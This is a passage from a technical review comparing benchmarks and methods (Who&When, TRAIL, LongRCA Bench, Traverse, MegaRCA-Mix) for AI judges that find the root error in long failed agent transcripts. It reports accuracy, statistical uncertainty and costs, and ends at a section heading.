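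A few very long traces raise these averages. Raj and colleagues put the median TRAIL trace at 100,000 tokens. The traces also have few steps for their length, averaging about eight spans in the GAIA part and 33 in the coding part. A GAIA trace therefore has about as many recorded events as a short Who&When log but usually far more text.

Scores tended to fall as traces got longer, but the correlation between length and joint accuracy was only −0.29, so a linear relationship with length accounts for about 8% of the variation. Part of the difficulty was categorizing the errors. On the GAIA traces, o3 found 53.5% of the spans that contained errors but only 9.2% of the pairs of span and category. It often identified the right span but categorized the error differently from the annotators.

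### Newer judges on Who&When

Raj and colleagues tested two 2026 models as judges on the 126 short Who&When logs. They used the original prompt for reading the whole log, which includes the correct answer, but put the log in a file for the judge to open and added a reminder that the first mistake can be early and easy to overlook. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 51.6% of the logs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 37.3%. GPT-4o had scored 12.5% with the original version of the prompt.

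LongRCA Bench reports a second test, which covers all 184 logs. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with five existing methods: the original three, FALAT, and ECHO, in which several model-written analyses vote on the answer. These methods found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of logs. The paper's own method, RCTA, found it in 41.8%.

GPT-4o's 2025 results, weighted by the number of logs, range from 10% to 20%, and random guessing scores 14%. The lowest new score is well above the highest old one, even counting the tests where GPT-4o was given the answer. Better tools cannot fully explain the improvement, because one of the five methods, which simply reads the whole log, scored about 10% with GPT-4o and at least 30.4% with DeepSeek's model.

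LongRCA reports only pooled scores for Who&When, so how much of this gain comes from the long logs is unknown. Its five methods each got between 56 and 67 logs right, and all of those could be among the 126 short logs. If DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5.5 on the short logs, it got 65 of them right, which would leave at most two correct answers among the 58 long Magentic-One logs. But it may well have done worse on the short logs and better on the long ones.

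Random guessing may also be too easy a standard. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing judges with three rules that don't use the log's content. One always names the first step, one the middle step and one the last. The evaluator picks the most accurate rule on a random half of the runs, measures its accuracy on the other half, and averages the results over many random splits to get A_pos. The judge's lead is L = Acc − A_pos, where Acc is the judge's accuracy.

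Such a rule might score well on Who&When, because the label is always the earliest decisive mistake, which may often fall near the start. If always naming the first step scored 25%, DeepSeek's 30.4% would be only about five points ahead of it, compared with 16 points ahead of random guessing. The new judges would still have improved on GPT-4o, but less of their accuracy would come from understanding the log.

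### Newer judges on TRAIL

Raj and colleagues also gave the two judges TRAIL's original prompt, again with each trace in a file. On the first pass, GPT-5.5 had a joint accuracy of 14.3% and Opus 4.8 had 13.3%. In three more runs, Opus scored between 12.9% and 15.2%. Both models improved when the researchers made them search the trace again.

On joint accuracy, the 2026 judges show no clear gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge of 2025. Their first-pass scores are slightly higher than Gemini's 11%, but that figure is close to the plain average of Gemini's scores on the two parts of the benchmark, which gives the 31 coding traces as much weight as the 117 GAIA traces. Raj and colleagues average over all 148 traces, and by that method Gemini scores about 15.5%.

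| Items | 2025 judge | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 short logs, answer given | GPT-4o: 12.5% | GPT-5.5: 51.6%; Opus 4.8: 37.3% |
| Who&When, all 184 logs | GPT-4o: 10–20% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 30.4–36.4% |
| TRAIL, all 148 traces | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 15.5% | GPT-5.5: 14.3%; Opus 4.8: 13.3% |

The newer judges did improve on another of TRAIL's measures, which checks whether the judge names the right categories of error for a trace, wherever they occur. Gemini's F1 score for categories was 0.389 on the GAIA traces and 0.148 on the coding traces. Over all traces, GPT-5.5 scored 0.429 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.482. The newer judges seem better at identifying the kinds of error in a trace, but not at matching the annotated errors to the right spans.

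The two measures may also diverge because the category score penalises a judge for naming categories that do not apply, while joint accuracy never penalises extra reports. A newer judge that reports fewer doubtful errors would improve its category score but could lose joint accuracy. Flat joint accuracy might therefore hide some progress.

Longer traces still seem harder to judge. Raj and colleagues divided the traces into three groups by file size and found that Opus 4.8 performed worse on larger files. The median file in the largest group was 2.6 megabytes, or roughly 600,000 tokens.

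But these results are weak evidence about million-token windows, because the judges chose what to read. On its first pass, Opus 4.8 read only about 20,000 tokens of distinct text per trace, although the prompt told it to examine every span. The median trace is 100,000 tokens long, but part of the gap is probably repetition, since agents' logs often copy earlier messages into later calls. Tools let the judge work on traces too long for its window, but they also let it leave parts of a trace unread.

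### Why the two benchmarks may have moved differently

Who&When and TRAIL differ in too many ways besides transcript length to show that better models solved short transcripts and left long ones as hard as before. One difference is the models that set their 2025 scores. GPT-4o, which set the main results on Who&When, was already an older model without extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested on TRAIL, had both extended reasoning and a million-token window.

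On TRAIL, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models are clearly better at judging long traces than their earlier ones. GPT-4.1 scored 2.8% on the GAIA traces and zero on the coding traces, or about 2% overall, while GPT-5.5 scored 14.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.7% on the GAIA traces and could not process the coding traces, while Opus 4.8 scored 13.3% on the full set. The newer models roughly match Google's best model from May 2025.

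The tasks differ too. A Who&When judge has to choose one step, and on the short logs it had at most ten steps to choose from and was given the correct answer to the agents' question. A TRAIL judge has to find about six errors, many of them trivial, and sort them into categories that Raj and colleagues suspect may overlap. When an error repeats, the judge must cite the first occurrence for most categories but the last for excessive tool use. A judge could interpret a trace correctly and still lose credit for choosing a similar category or citing the wrong occurrence, which would lower scores on traces of any length.

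Errors in the human labels limit how high a good judge can score. When reviewers checked 63 of TRAIL's traces, they changed the labels on 5% to 6% of spans. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, but the reviewers started from existing labels. People who label a trace from scratch might disagree more. The percentage also counts spans without any error, so the share of error labels that changed was probably higher. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that reliable labels are hard to produce for very large logs. Mistaken labels could therefore lower scores more on TRAIL than on the short logs of Who&When.

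Both datasets have been public since 2025, so a newer model may have seen some of their labels during training. This could inflate the gain on Who&When, although it would presumably have helped on TRAIL as well.

The gain on short logs is large enough to hold up despite most of these doubts. A longer context window cannot explain it, because those logs already fitted easily into GPT-4o's window. The newer models are better at diagnosing a failure once they have read about it. It would be cheap to check whether that ability carries over to the Magentic-One logs, where GPT-4o's score fell to almost zero, because reading all 58 once takes about a million tokens, or around $10 of input for GPT-6 Astra.

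## LongRCA Bench: finding the first error in long failed runs

The 58 long logs in Who&When are too few to show how well newer judges handle long runs. Zhang and colleagues built LongRCA Bench to test judges on longer histories. It contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, compared with an average of 22 in Who&When. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps follow the error that caused the failure, and in 28.4% more than 100 do. Five judge models also read the same 200 runs in six ways, so readers can compare the effect of a better model with the effect of a better way of reading.

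The runs have many steps but only a moderate amount of text. They average about 182,000 characters, or roughly 45,000 tokens, and the longest has about 300,000 tokens. Every run fits in a million-token context window, so lack of space does not explain why a judge with a window that size fails on this benchmark.

### The runs and their labels

The runs come from five sets of tasks: 685 from travel planning, 177 from web tasks, 128 from software repair, 108 from customer services and 42 from command-line work. Three models (MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus) made the errors themselves while attempting the tasks, and none were planted.

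Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. They named the responsible role in the agent team, identified the root step and wrote down their reasons. They also saw the official evaluator's result, which the judges see only if it appears in the transcript. Two experts settled disagreements, and a final check of 1,200 runs removed 60 whose labels were ambiguous, invalid or poorly supported.

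The benchmark defines the root as the earliest unrepaired error. Because most runs involve teams of agents, it also has rules for deciding who started an error. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out, the root is the instruction. If the second agent departs from a sound instruction, the root is that agent's own step. A checker's failure to catch an existing error is never the root. In one software run of 162 steps, an instruction at step 27 asked for a new parser but didn't say to connect it to the function that would use it. The root is step 27, although the missing connection only shows up in code that another agent wrote later.

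Exact scoring can be harsh. In the travel-planning run from the first section, the agent misread the prices of five properties in a single output, which the transcript splits into steps 73 to 77. It eventually booked the property from step 74. The label is step 73, so a judge gets no credit for naming step 74, where the price that broke the budget first appears. The search result also didn't state that the prices were per night, so a judge would have to know or guess the pricing rule of the TravelPlanner task set.

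### How RCTA reads a run

Zhang and colleagues also propose a structured way of reading, called Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA). It needs no training and works with any judge model:

1. A program cuts the transcript into segments, normally of up to 32,000 characters and 80 steps. Each segment after the first begins with up to five steps from the one before.
2. The judge summarises each segment and lists steps that may bear on the failure.
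3. The judge combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run.
4. A program ranks the listed steps, keeps up to 80 and fetches their original text. It also fetches the latest relevant instruction that one agent gave another before each of these steps, if there is one.
5. The judge reads the outline, the summaries and the original text together. It decides whether the error was already in an instruction or arose later, then names the root step and the responsible role. A program checks that the step and the cited evidence exist, and asks once more if they don't.

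On the monitor run, this procedure could put steps 12, 96, 140 and 150 side by side in their original wording, but only if the judge had listed step 12 while reading the first segment, before reaching the payment failure.

RCTA does often lose the root at this stage. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 200 runs, the fetched text included the true root in 63.0% of runs, but the judge's final answer was correct in only 28.0%. Even when the fetched text included the root, the judge named it less than half the time. So finding the evidence is only part of the difficulty, as the long-context reading tests also suggested.

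### Five judges and six ways of reading

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew 40 runs from each of the five sources. The judges were two DeepSeek models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. The table gives exact step accuracy in percent.

| Method | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 7.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
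| Step by step | 6.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Binary search | 7.5 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| ECHO | 13.0 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| FALAT | 2.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| RCTA | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 13.5 |

With only 200 runs, some of these differences could be due to chance. The standard error of a score p on n runs is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error for GPT-5.6 Sol reading whole transcripts is √(0.17 × 0.83/200), or 2.7 percentage points. For V4-Flash it is 1.9 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.7² + 1.9²), or about 3.2 points. Sol's lead of 9.5 points is about three times that, so a stronger model helps with whole-transcript judging. The 4-point gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro is much less certain.

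Splitting up the transcript does not reliably help a strong judge. With Sol, three of the four older structured methods did worse than whole-transcript judging. The fourth, ECHO, did 1.5 points better, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.8 points. RCTA beat whole-transcript judging with Sol by 13 points, about three times the standard error of 4.2. This is strong evidence that even a model as good as Sol can still benefit from help with reading.

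The independence assumption holds only approximately, since every method read the same runs. RCTA also leads in a paired comparison, which allows for this. With Sol, RCTA found the root in 40 runs where ECHO missed it, and the reverse happened in 17. The 95% confidence interval for RCTA's lead is 4.5 to 19 points.

How a judge read the transcript mattered more than which of the four stronger models was the judge. V4-Flash with RCTA scored 10 points higher than Sol reading whole transcripts, and with RCTA the four models were within 4.5 points of one another. Qwen3.5-35B also improved with RCTA, but its 13.5% was still below Sol's 17.0% without it. A structured method also needs a capable model. FALAT, which traces dependencies between steps, scored 2.5% with V4-Flash and 18.0% with Kimi K3.

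It is unclear whether better models will make RCTA unnecessary. Its lead over whole-transcript judging fell from 19.5 points with V4-Flash to 16.5 with V4-Pro and 13.0 with Sol, but it was 20.5 with Kimi K3. Each lead has a standard error of about four points, so these results are not enough to establish a trend.

RCTA's advantage is also smaller for a developer who only needs to know roughly where to look. Sol's answer was within five steps of the root in 34.0% of runs when it read the whole transcript and in 42.0% with RCTA, a difference of less than two standard errors.

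Some of RCTA's gain comes from fetching earlier instructions. In 41 of the 80 software-repair and command-line runs, the root error was a faulty instruction. V4-Flash found 51.2% of these errors with full RCTA and 24.4% without the fetching step. In the other 39 runs, fetching made no difference. RCTA's final prompt also includes the benchmark's rules for deciding whether the error lies in an instruction or its execution. If the older methods' prompts left these rules out, part of RCTA's lead comes from having the annotators' labelling rules. Instruction handling can't explain all of the lead, since some of the runs that only RCTA solved contain no marked instructions from one agent to another. Leaving out the software runs also reduces RCTA's average lead over ECHO across the four stronger judges only from 11.6 to 8.3 points.

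RCTA's answers are not very stable from one repetition to the next. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure three times on 30 runs, it found the root in 8, 9 and 13 of them. Any two repetitions named the same step in only 50% to 57% of the runs.

The methods also succeed on different runs. Across the four stronger judges, at least one of the older methods found the root in 43 runs where RCTA never did, and RCTA found it in 26 runs where none of the older methods did. In 56 of the 200 runs, no combination of judge and method found the root. Picking the right answer for each run could therefore do much better than using RCTA alone, but the experiment doesn't show how to pick it.

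### How much of the difficulty is length

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy by length for V4-Flash on the full benchmark. They divided the runs into five groups by number of steps.

| Steps in run | Runs | Whole transcript | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
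| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

All three methods were most accurate on the shortest runs. As runs got longer, the accuracy of whole-transcript judging fell almost to zero, while RCTA's dropped once and then showed no steady decline. On the longest runs, RCTA was about twelve times as accurate as whole-transcript judging.

But the groups contain different kinds of tasks. The customer-service and web runs average fewer than 60 steps, the travel runs 166 and the software runs 287. Much of the drop after the first group may therefore come from the switch to travel-planning and software-repair tasks, which could be harder to diagnose at any length. In the shortest group, 145 runs have exactly 63 steps, and most of these are probably web tasks that reached a limit.

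Comparing runs from the same source removes some of this problem. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the 685 travel-planning runs by amount of text, whole-transcript accuracy fell from 10.1% in the shortest third to 1.3% in the longest, a drop of about four times its standard error. RCTA's accuracy fell only from 21.5% to 17.5%, which could be chance. Transcripts in the longest third have about 46,000 to 126,000 tokens, so V4-Flash almost never found the root when given whole transcripts far shorter than a million tokens.

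This is the benchmark's best evidence that long text makes whole-transcript judging less accurate and that structured reading can reduce the effect. It is not a controlled experiment, because three different agents produced the travel runs and harder tasks may have led to longer transcripts. RCTA's accuracy also fell with length on software repair, from 50.0% in the third of transcripts with the least text to 20.9% in the third with the most.

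The number of steps after the error seems to affect accuracy less consistently than the amount of text does. In travel planning, RCTA did slightly better when more steps followed the error, and whole-transcript accuracy stayed between 3.5% and 5.2%. In the web tasks, both methods did worst when the error was furthest from the end. Zhang and colleagues report these patterns only for V4-Flash. Sol might lose less accuracy on long runs, since it was more than twice as accurate overall.

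### How well people agree on the root

Even people who read the whole run often disagree about what caused it to fail. Before the experts resolved disagreements, 294 runs had labels from at least two annotators, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two labels matched exactly in 40.3% of pairs and were within five steps of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, they were more than 20 steps apart, so annotators were often blaming different events rather than choosing different steps of the same event.

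A perfect score is therefore an unrealistic target. Zhang and colleagues also scored V4-Flash on the same 294 runs against individual annotators' labels, drawn at random. On average, it matched the annotator in 8.3% of runs with whole-transcript judging, 17.6% with ECHO and 23.5% with RCTA. The RCTA figure is more than half the rate at which two people agree, while the whole-transcript figure is about a fifth of that rate.

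The 40.3% is not a strict ceiling, since the experts' final labels may be more reliable than a single student's. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main labelling phase had only one annotator, so many final labels rest on one reading and a later check. Mistaken labels would lower every method's score, but they don't seem to explain RCTA's lead, since RCTA came first on exact step accuracy in all 10,000 random draws of the human labels.

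The annotators used factual summaries written by a preview version of V4-Flash to navigate long runs, and RCTA also relies on summaries, written by the judge. If summaries tend to obscure certain errors, both the annotators and RCTA may miss them, which would make RCTA look better than it is.

Annotators probably agree less on longer runs too. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labeled each of 400 customer-service runs and 110 software runs. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 91.2% of the time on the customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, and 66.7% of the time on the software runs that were kept, which average 120 steps. The second figure excludes 24 software runs on which no two annotators agreed, and including them would lower it to about 52%. The two sets of runs also differ in subject matter, but less certain labels may explain some of the decline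 in judges' scores on long runs.

These percentages are much higher than LongRCA Bench's, perhaps because Qi and colleagues gave their annotators answers suggested by three models. People who see the same suggestions are more likely to agree, even when the suggestions are wrong.

### Other judges on the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tests six judges on Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 runs from software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. The judges must find the first mistake, defined as the earliest wrong decision that takes the agent off any path to a solution, given what it knew at the time. The agent may recover from this mistake, so the mistake doesn't necessarily cause a failure. Two annotators agreed well on its location (Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

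The judges did poorly here too. The best exact scores were 26.8% on software repair, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% on command-line work, by GPT-5.5. These runs average only about 30 steps. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% on the biological runs, which average ten steps, but only 38 of those were failed runs.

Traverse is harder than LongRCA Bench in one respect, because the judge is not told whether a run contains a mistake. If it calls a failed run clean, it also misses the step where the mistake occurred. For software repair, the next table separates failures to detect a mistake from failures to locate it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

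| Judge | Failed runs flagged | First mistake found | Found, among flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 26.8% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 21.9% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 7.2% | 23% |

Opus 4.6 found the first error about a third as often as GPT-5.5, mostly because it marked two thirds of the failed runs as correct. Among the runs each model marked as failed, the two were almost equally good at finding the error.

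*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* presents detecting a mistake as far easier than locating it. The best F1 scores for detection are 69.9% on software repair and 88.2% on command-line work, only slightly above the 67.5% and 85.7% that a judge would score by flagging every run. That baseline is high because failed runs make up 51% and 75% of the two sets.

Traverse provides little evidence about the effect of length. Exact accuracy was higher on the ten-step biological runs than on the software runs, but the subject matter also differed. The command-line runs are slightly longer than the software runs, yet most judges did better on them. The paper claims that judges' errors are largest on the longest runs within each domain, but the figure it cites has only a placeholder number. The error measure it cites is partly the average distance in steps from the right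 answer, which can grow simply because wrong guesses can be farther off in a longer run.

As a further remedy, the same project trained a judge for the task, a 4-billion-parameter model called Scout, on 1,904 runs with human labels for each step. Scout reportedly finds the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges, even in biological runs, a domain absent from its training data. If that result holds elsewhere, training models to judge transcripts may help more than general improvements in context length or reasoning.

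### What structured reading costs

RCTA needs one call to the judge for each segment, plus two more. A typical run in LongRCA Bench has at least six segments, so it takes about eight calls. The judge reads the whole transcript once in pieces, and may then reread up to 80 of its roughly 156 steps, along with the summaries. This is perhaps twice the input of whole-transcript judging, and the text the judge writes would add more computation. Since the methods had unequal budgets, extra computation may explain some of RCTA's lead.

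TrajDebug, a method proposed by Qi and colleagues, gives some idea of how much a judge can gain from extra computation. It rewrites every step at three levels of detail and checks each step for errors, accepting an error only if the judge can quote both the mistake and the text it contradicts. It then groups repeated errors, sets aside those that the agent repaired or that had no lasting effect, and asks the judge to choose among the rest. Qi and colleagues compared TrajDebug with direct prompting, which asks for the critical step in a single request, on seven sets of runs. They used Qwen3-235B for all three methods in the table.

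| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 25.7% | 34,530 |
| Majority vote of 40 direct prompts | 29.6% | 1,403,850 |
| TrajDebug | 34.1% | 1,382,243 |

TrajDebug gained 8.4 points over a single prompt but used 40 times as many tokens. Voting gained 3.9 points using about as many tokens as TrajDebug, so nearly half of TrajDebug's improvement might be achievable without structured reading. The remaining 4.5 points are better evidence that the structure helps.

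This comparison does not test a long context window, because Qi and colleagues cut each step to 2,048 characters and the direct prompt to 16,384 tokens to fit the model's limits. On a long software run, these cuts could remove the decisive step or the evidence against it. Allowing more characters per step did not improve accuracy, but they apparently kept the limit on the whole prompt.

The gain on long runs is also uncertain. On the 86 software runs, TrajDebug found the critical step in 21 and the single prompt found it in 15, a difference of about one standard error. With a single prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31.3% across the seven sets, 2.8 points below TrajDebug with Qwen, so a developer could get most of the benefit by paying for a better model.

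At GPT-6 Astra's input price, 1.38 million tokens would cost about $14 per diagnosed run, compared with 35 cents for the single prompt. The true difference would depend on how many were output tokens, which cost more. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how a developer uses the diagnosis. Qi and colleagues turned the steps each method identified into advice in the same format and had an agent retry its failed tasks. On software repair, the agent's success rate rose from 72% to 78% with advice from the single prompt and to 80% with advice from TrajDebug. On two sets of customer-service tasks, TrajDebug's advice raised the success rate by 2.0 and 2.6 points more than the single prompt's.

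## MegaRCA-Mix: records of hundreds of thousands of tokens

The average run in LongRCA Bench has about 45,000 tokens. In September 2026, Raj and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released MegaRCA-Mix, a set of 50 failures whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens. The judges use tools to open and search these records, so the study tests how well they search a large record, not whether they can take it in all at once.

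### The records and their labels

The failures come from Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks from 29 existing benchmarks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 6,627 tasks and kept those that three leading models solved in at most a third of attempts. AI and human reviewers then removed broken tasks. The best combination they tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, solved only 28% of the final set.

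Raj and colleagues produced the failures by running Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same two models were also the main judges, so each diagnosed some of its own failures and might have missed a mistake for the same reason it made it.

Each record contains the agent's transcript, the run's configuration, program logs, the output of the grader that scored the run, and files from the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent worked). The median record length of 286,000 tokens includes all of this, so the transcripts themselves are shorter.

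Human annotators labelled the first consequential error in each run with the two components that were interacting, the one at fault and the type of failure. The fault can lie outside the agent's model, for example with a broken environment or a grader that checks for something not in the instructions. Raj and colleagues give no figure for how well the annotators agreed.

They score a judge by comparing the failure categories it names, A, with the labelled categories, B:

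F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

A judge that names one of two labelled categories and nothing else scores 0.67. If the annotators accept several sets of categories, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all 50 trials.

This measure does not depend on which step the judge blames, so a judge that blamed step 96 of the monitor run instead of step 12 could still get full marks by choosing the right category. A score of 0.6 on MegaRCA-Mix therefore can't be compared directly with the 30% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved with RCTA on LongRCA Bench, where the judge had to name the exact step.

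### Two ways of asking again

Continual Search, the method Raj and colleagues propose, keeps the judge working in one session for four turns. On MegaRCA-Mix, it works as follows:

1. The judge examines the record and gives a first diagnosis.
2. A new instruction calls that diagnosis untested. It tells the judge to reread the run from the start, work out the answer again and keep whichever version has better evidence.
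3. The next instruction lists the files the judge has not opened and tells it to read them all in full. The judge may now change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only if it can quote the evidence exactly.
4. The last instruction repeats this for any files that remain unopened.

The control, Passive Continuation, starts from the same first diagnosis. It then gives the judge three further instructions, but only to reconsider and reverify its answer. If both procedures help equally, the benefit probably comes from asking the judge again rather than from the instructions to search.

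The next table shows the first answer and the answer after four turns of each procedure on MegaRCA-Mix and four older benchmarks, in order of median length. It gives the F1 score for error categories for TRAIL, and the share of runs in which the judge found the right place for the last three benchmarks.

| Benchmark, median tokens | GPT-5.5, first | GPT-5.5, passive | GPT-5.5, search | Opus 4.8, first | Opus 4.8, passive | Opus 4.8, search |
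|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, 286,000 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| TRAIL, 100,000 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TELBench, 39,000 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx, 7,200 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Who&When (short logs), 2,400 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus gained almost nothing from Passive Continuation, in which the judge reconsiders its answer, but gained 0.137 from Continual Search, in which it searches further. GPT-5.5 gained 0.213 from either procedure, so searching further gave it no more than being asked again. The procedure also affected which model scored higher. Opus led on first answers and after Continual Search, while GPT-5.5 led after Passive Continuation.

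These results come from one run of each judge on 50 trials. Opus scored 0.129 higher when it searched than when it reconsidered, a difference equivalent to six or seven fully correct diagnoses.

GPT-5.5 may have gained so much from a bare request to reconsider because of how the first prompt was written. The prompt described the task as the first of two turns, with the second building on its result, so GPT-5.5 may have left some checking for later. It also included instructions, for every turn, to look for the first failure, criticise its own conclusions and consider faults outside the model, which gave the judge more to go on when asked to reconsider. The first scores also don't cleanly measure one independent reading, because the prompt included earlier votes on the same trial.

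TRAIL gives firmer evidence for searching, because Raj and colleagues ran Opus four times on its 148 traces. On average, searching raised the category score by 0.059, compared with 0.012 for reconsidering. Searching beat reconsidering in all four runs, by 0.021 to 0.064.

On TRAIL's joint accuracy, which requires the judge to get both an error's location and its category right, GPT-5.5 rose from 14.3% to 20.7% with Continual Search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored roughly 15.5% in 2025, but with only one pass. Joint accuracy also favours extra turns because it never penalises wrongly reported errors, and TRAIL's prompts for later turns tell the judge to report more errors and keep earlier ones unless it has a specific reason to drop them. Passive Continuation used the same rule but reached only 17.0%, so the search instructions seem to have helped.

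TELBench adds little because it has only 33 research runs. Judges must find the earliest harmful error in each run, and each judge got two more right after searching than it had at first.

### How much the judge had read

Raj and colleagues attribute these gains to evidence the judge had not read when it made its first diagnosis. To test this, they counted the tokens that Opus's file-reading tool returned, leaving out repeated passages. On TRAIL, the count rose from about 20,000 tokens at the first answer to 24,000 after four turns of Continual Search, but only to 21,000 with Passive Continuation.

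All of these amounts are far below the 512,000-token inputs on which Yen and colleagues tested the same model. A larger context window would therefore not have led Opus to read more of a typical trace.

The count probably understates how much Opus saw, though, because it covers only the file-reading tool, and the judge could also print and search text from the command line. For large files, the TRAIL prompt recommended those other methods over reading the whole file. Opus may have seen much more than 20,000 tokens before its first answer, and more than the extra 4,000 between its first and last answers.

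On MegaRCA-Mix, Raj and colleagues also tracked which files Opus opened. It had opened 70.5% of the files when it first answered. Passive Continuation raised this to 75.6% and Continual Search to 98.5%. The difference is unsurprising because only Continual Search gave the judge a list of what it had missed.

One trial from GAIA2, a benchmark that simulates a user's phone and messages, shows why the extra files can matter. The user asked the agent to schedule an event, email a friend about it and, if the friend could not come, accept whatever date he suggested. The agent sent the email, waited and got no reply. Opus first attributed the failure to the agent giving up too soon, because its 180-second wait had lasted only about three seconds in real time. In the third turn, Opus opened the configuration file and the console log and found that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated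 time and that the environment had delivered nothing. It then attributed the failure to the environment, which matched the human label.

In their own audit, Shi and colleagues found a similar fault. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached their human reviewers, the software that ran the tasks never triggered the events the grader was waiting for. A developer comparing several of these runs might have noticed the pattern quickly, but the judge had to diagnose each trial separately.

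A judge could also settle such questions by running code. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) presents AutoTriage, which investigates failures on a software benchmark and separates agents' errors from defects in the tasks. Its best version, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running tests, reached a kappa of 0.833, close to the 0.929 between human annotators. The sandbox helped some models more than others.

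Unread files explain only part of the improvement on MegaRCA-Mix. Raj and colleagues separately measured how often Opus recognised that the benchmark itself was at fault. It did so in 5% of these cases in its first answers and 50% in its second, with no false alarms. The third and fourth turns, which list the unopened files, did not raise that rate, so the whole gain apparently came from rereading the run from the start. The GAIA2 correction in the third turn should have raised the rate slightly, so Opus may have lost another correct diagnosis at the same time.

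Raj and colleagues call the result more reliable than Automated Benchmark Analysis, a tool for auditing benchmarks, because its F1 score was 0.67 against the tool's 0.63. The tool caught 83% of the faulty cases, though about half of its flags were wrong. Someone repairing a benchmark might prefer checking some false alarms to missing half the faults.

A judge can also open the right file and still give the wrong diagnosis. After four turns of Continual Search, Opus had opened nearly every file but scored only 0.608. It probably overlooked or misinterpreted some of the evidence in those files, just as V4-Flash often named the wrong step on LongRCA Bench when the correct one was in the text it was given. Some human labels may also be wrong. The study's title, *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, fits the initial difficulty of finding the evidence better than the errors that remain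 after the search.

### Voting and stronger models

Four turns cost more than one, so a developer might get the same benefit by spending that money on independent answers. Raj and colleagues tested this on TRAIL with a majority vote among four answers from the same model, and with a vote among answers from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Scores are again F1 for error categories, and costs are averages per trace.

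| Method | Opus 4.8 | Cost | GPT-5.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.482 | $1.59 | 0.429 | $2.22 |
| Vote of four answers | 0.430 | $6.52 | 0.383 | $8.65 |
| Vote of four models | 0.431 | $4.73 | 0.431 | $4.73 |
| Continual Search | 0.543 | $3.43 | 0.494 | $5.83 |

Voting among four answers from one model used more computation than Continual Search but scored lower than a single answer. Extra computation alone therefore cannot explain Continual Search's gain.

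However, the way the votes were combined may explain much of their poor performance. TRAIL requires a list of errors, and a majority vote discards any error that only one reading finds. If each reading has a 50% chance of finding a certain error, at least one of four readings will find it 94% of the time, but three or more will find it only 31% of the time. In Continual Search, the judge is told to add to its list instead, so merging the four lists would have been a closer comparison, although it would also have kept more false alarms. Voting can help when the judge must choose a single step, as it did in the test by Qi and colleagues.

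Raj and colleagues also compared models of different tiers on TRAIL. After four turns of Continual Search, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498, with Sonnet costing about 64% as much as Fable. The difference of 0.007 is too small to show that Sonnet is better, since Opus 4.8's scores ranged from 0.505 to 0.543 when the researchers repeated the test. Raising the reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

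Searching improved every model tested, and Sonnet with Continual Search beat Fable's first answer. For traces like these, more searching with a cheaper model looks like a good use of a developer's budget. But one benchmark isn't enough to support the claim by Raj and colleagues that effective search "supersedes raw model scale". TRAIL's overlapping categories and imperfect labels may also hide real differences between good judges. On LongRCA Bench, the smallest model still did worse than the others even with structured reading.

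### When more turns do harm

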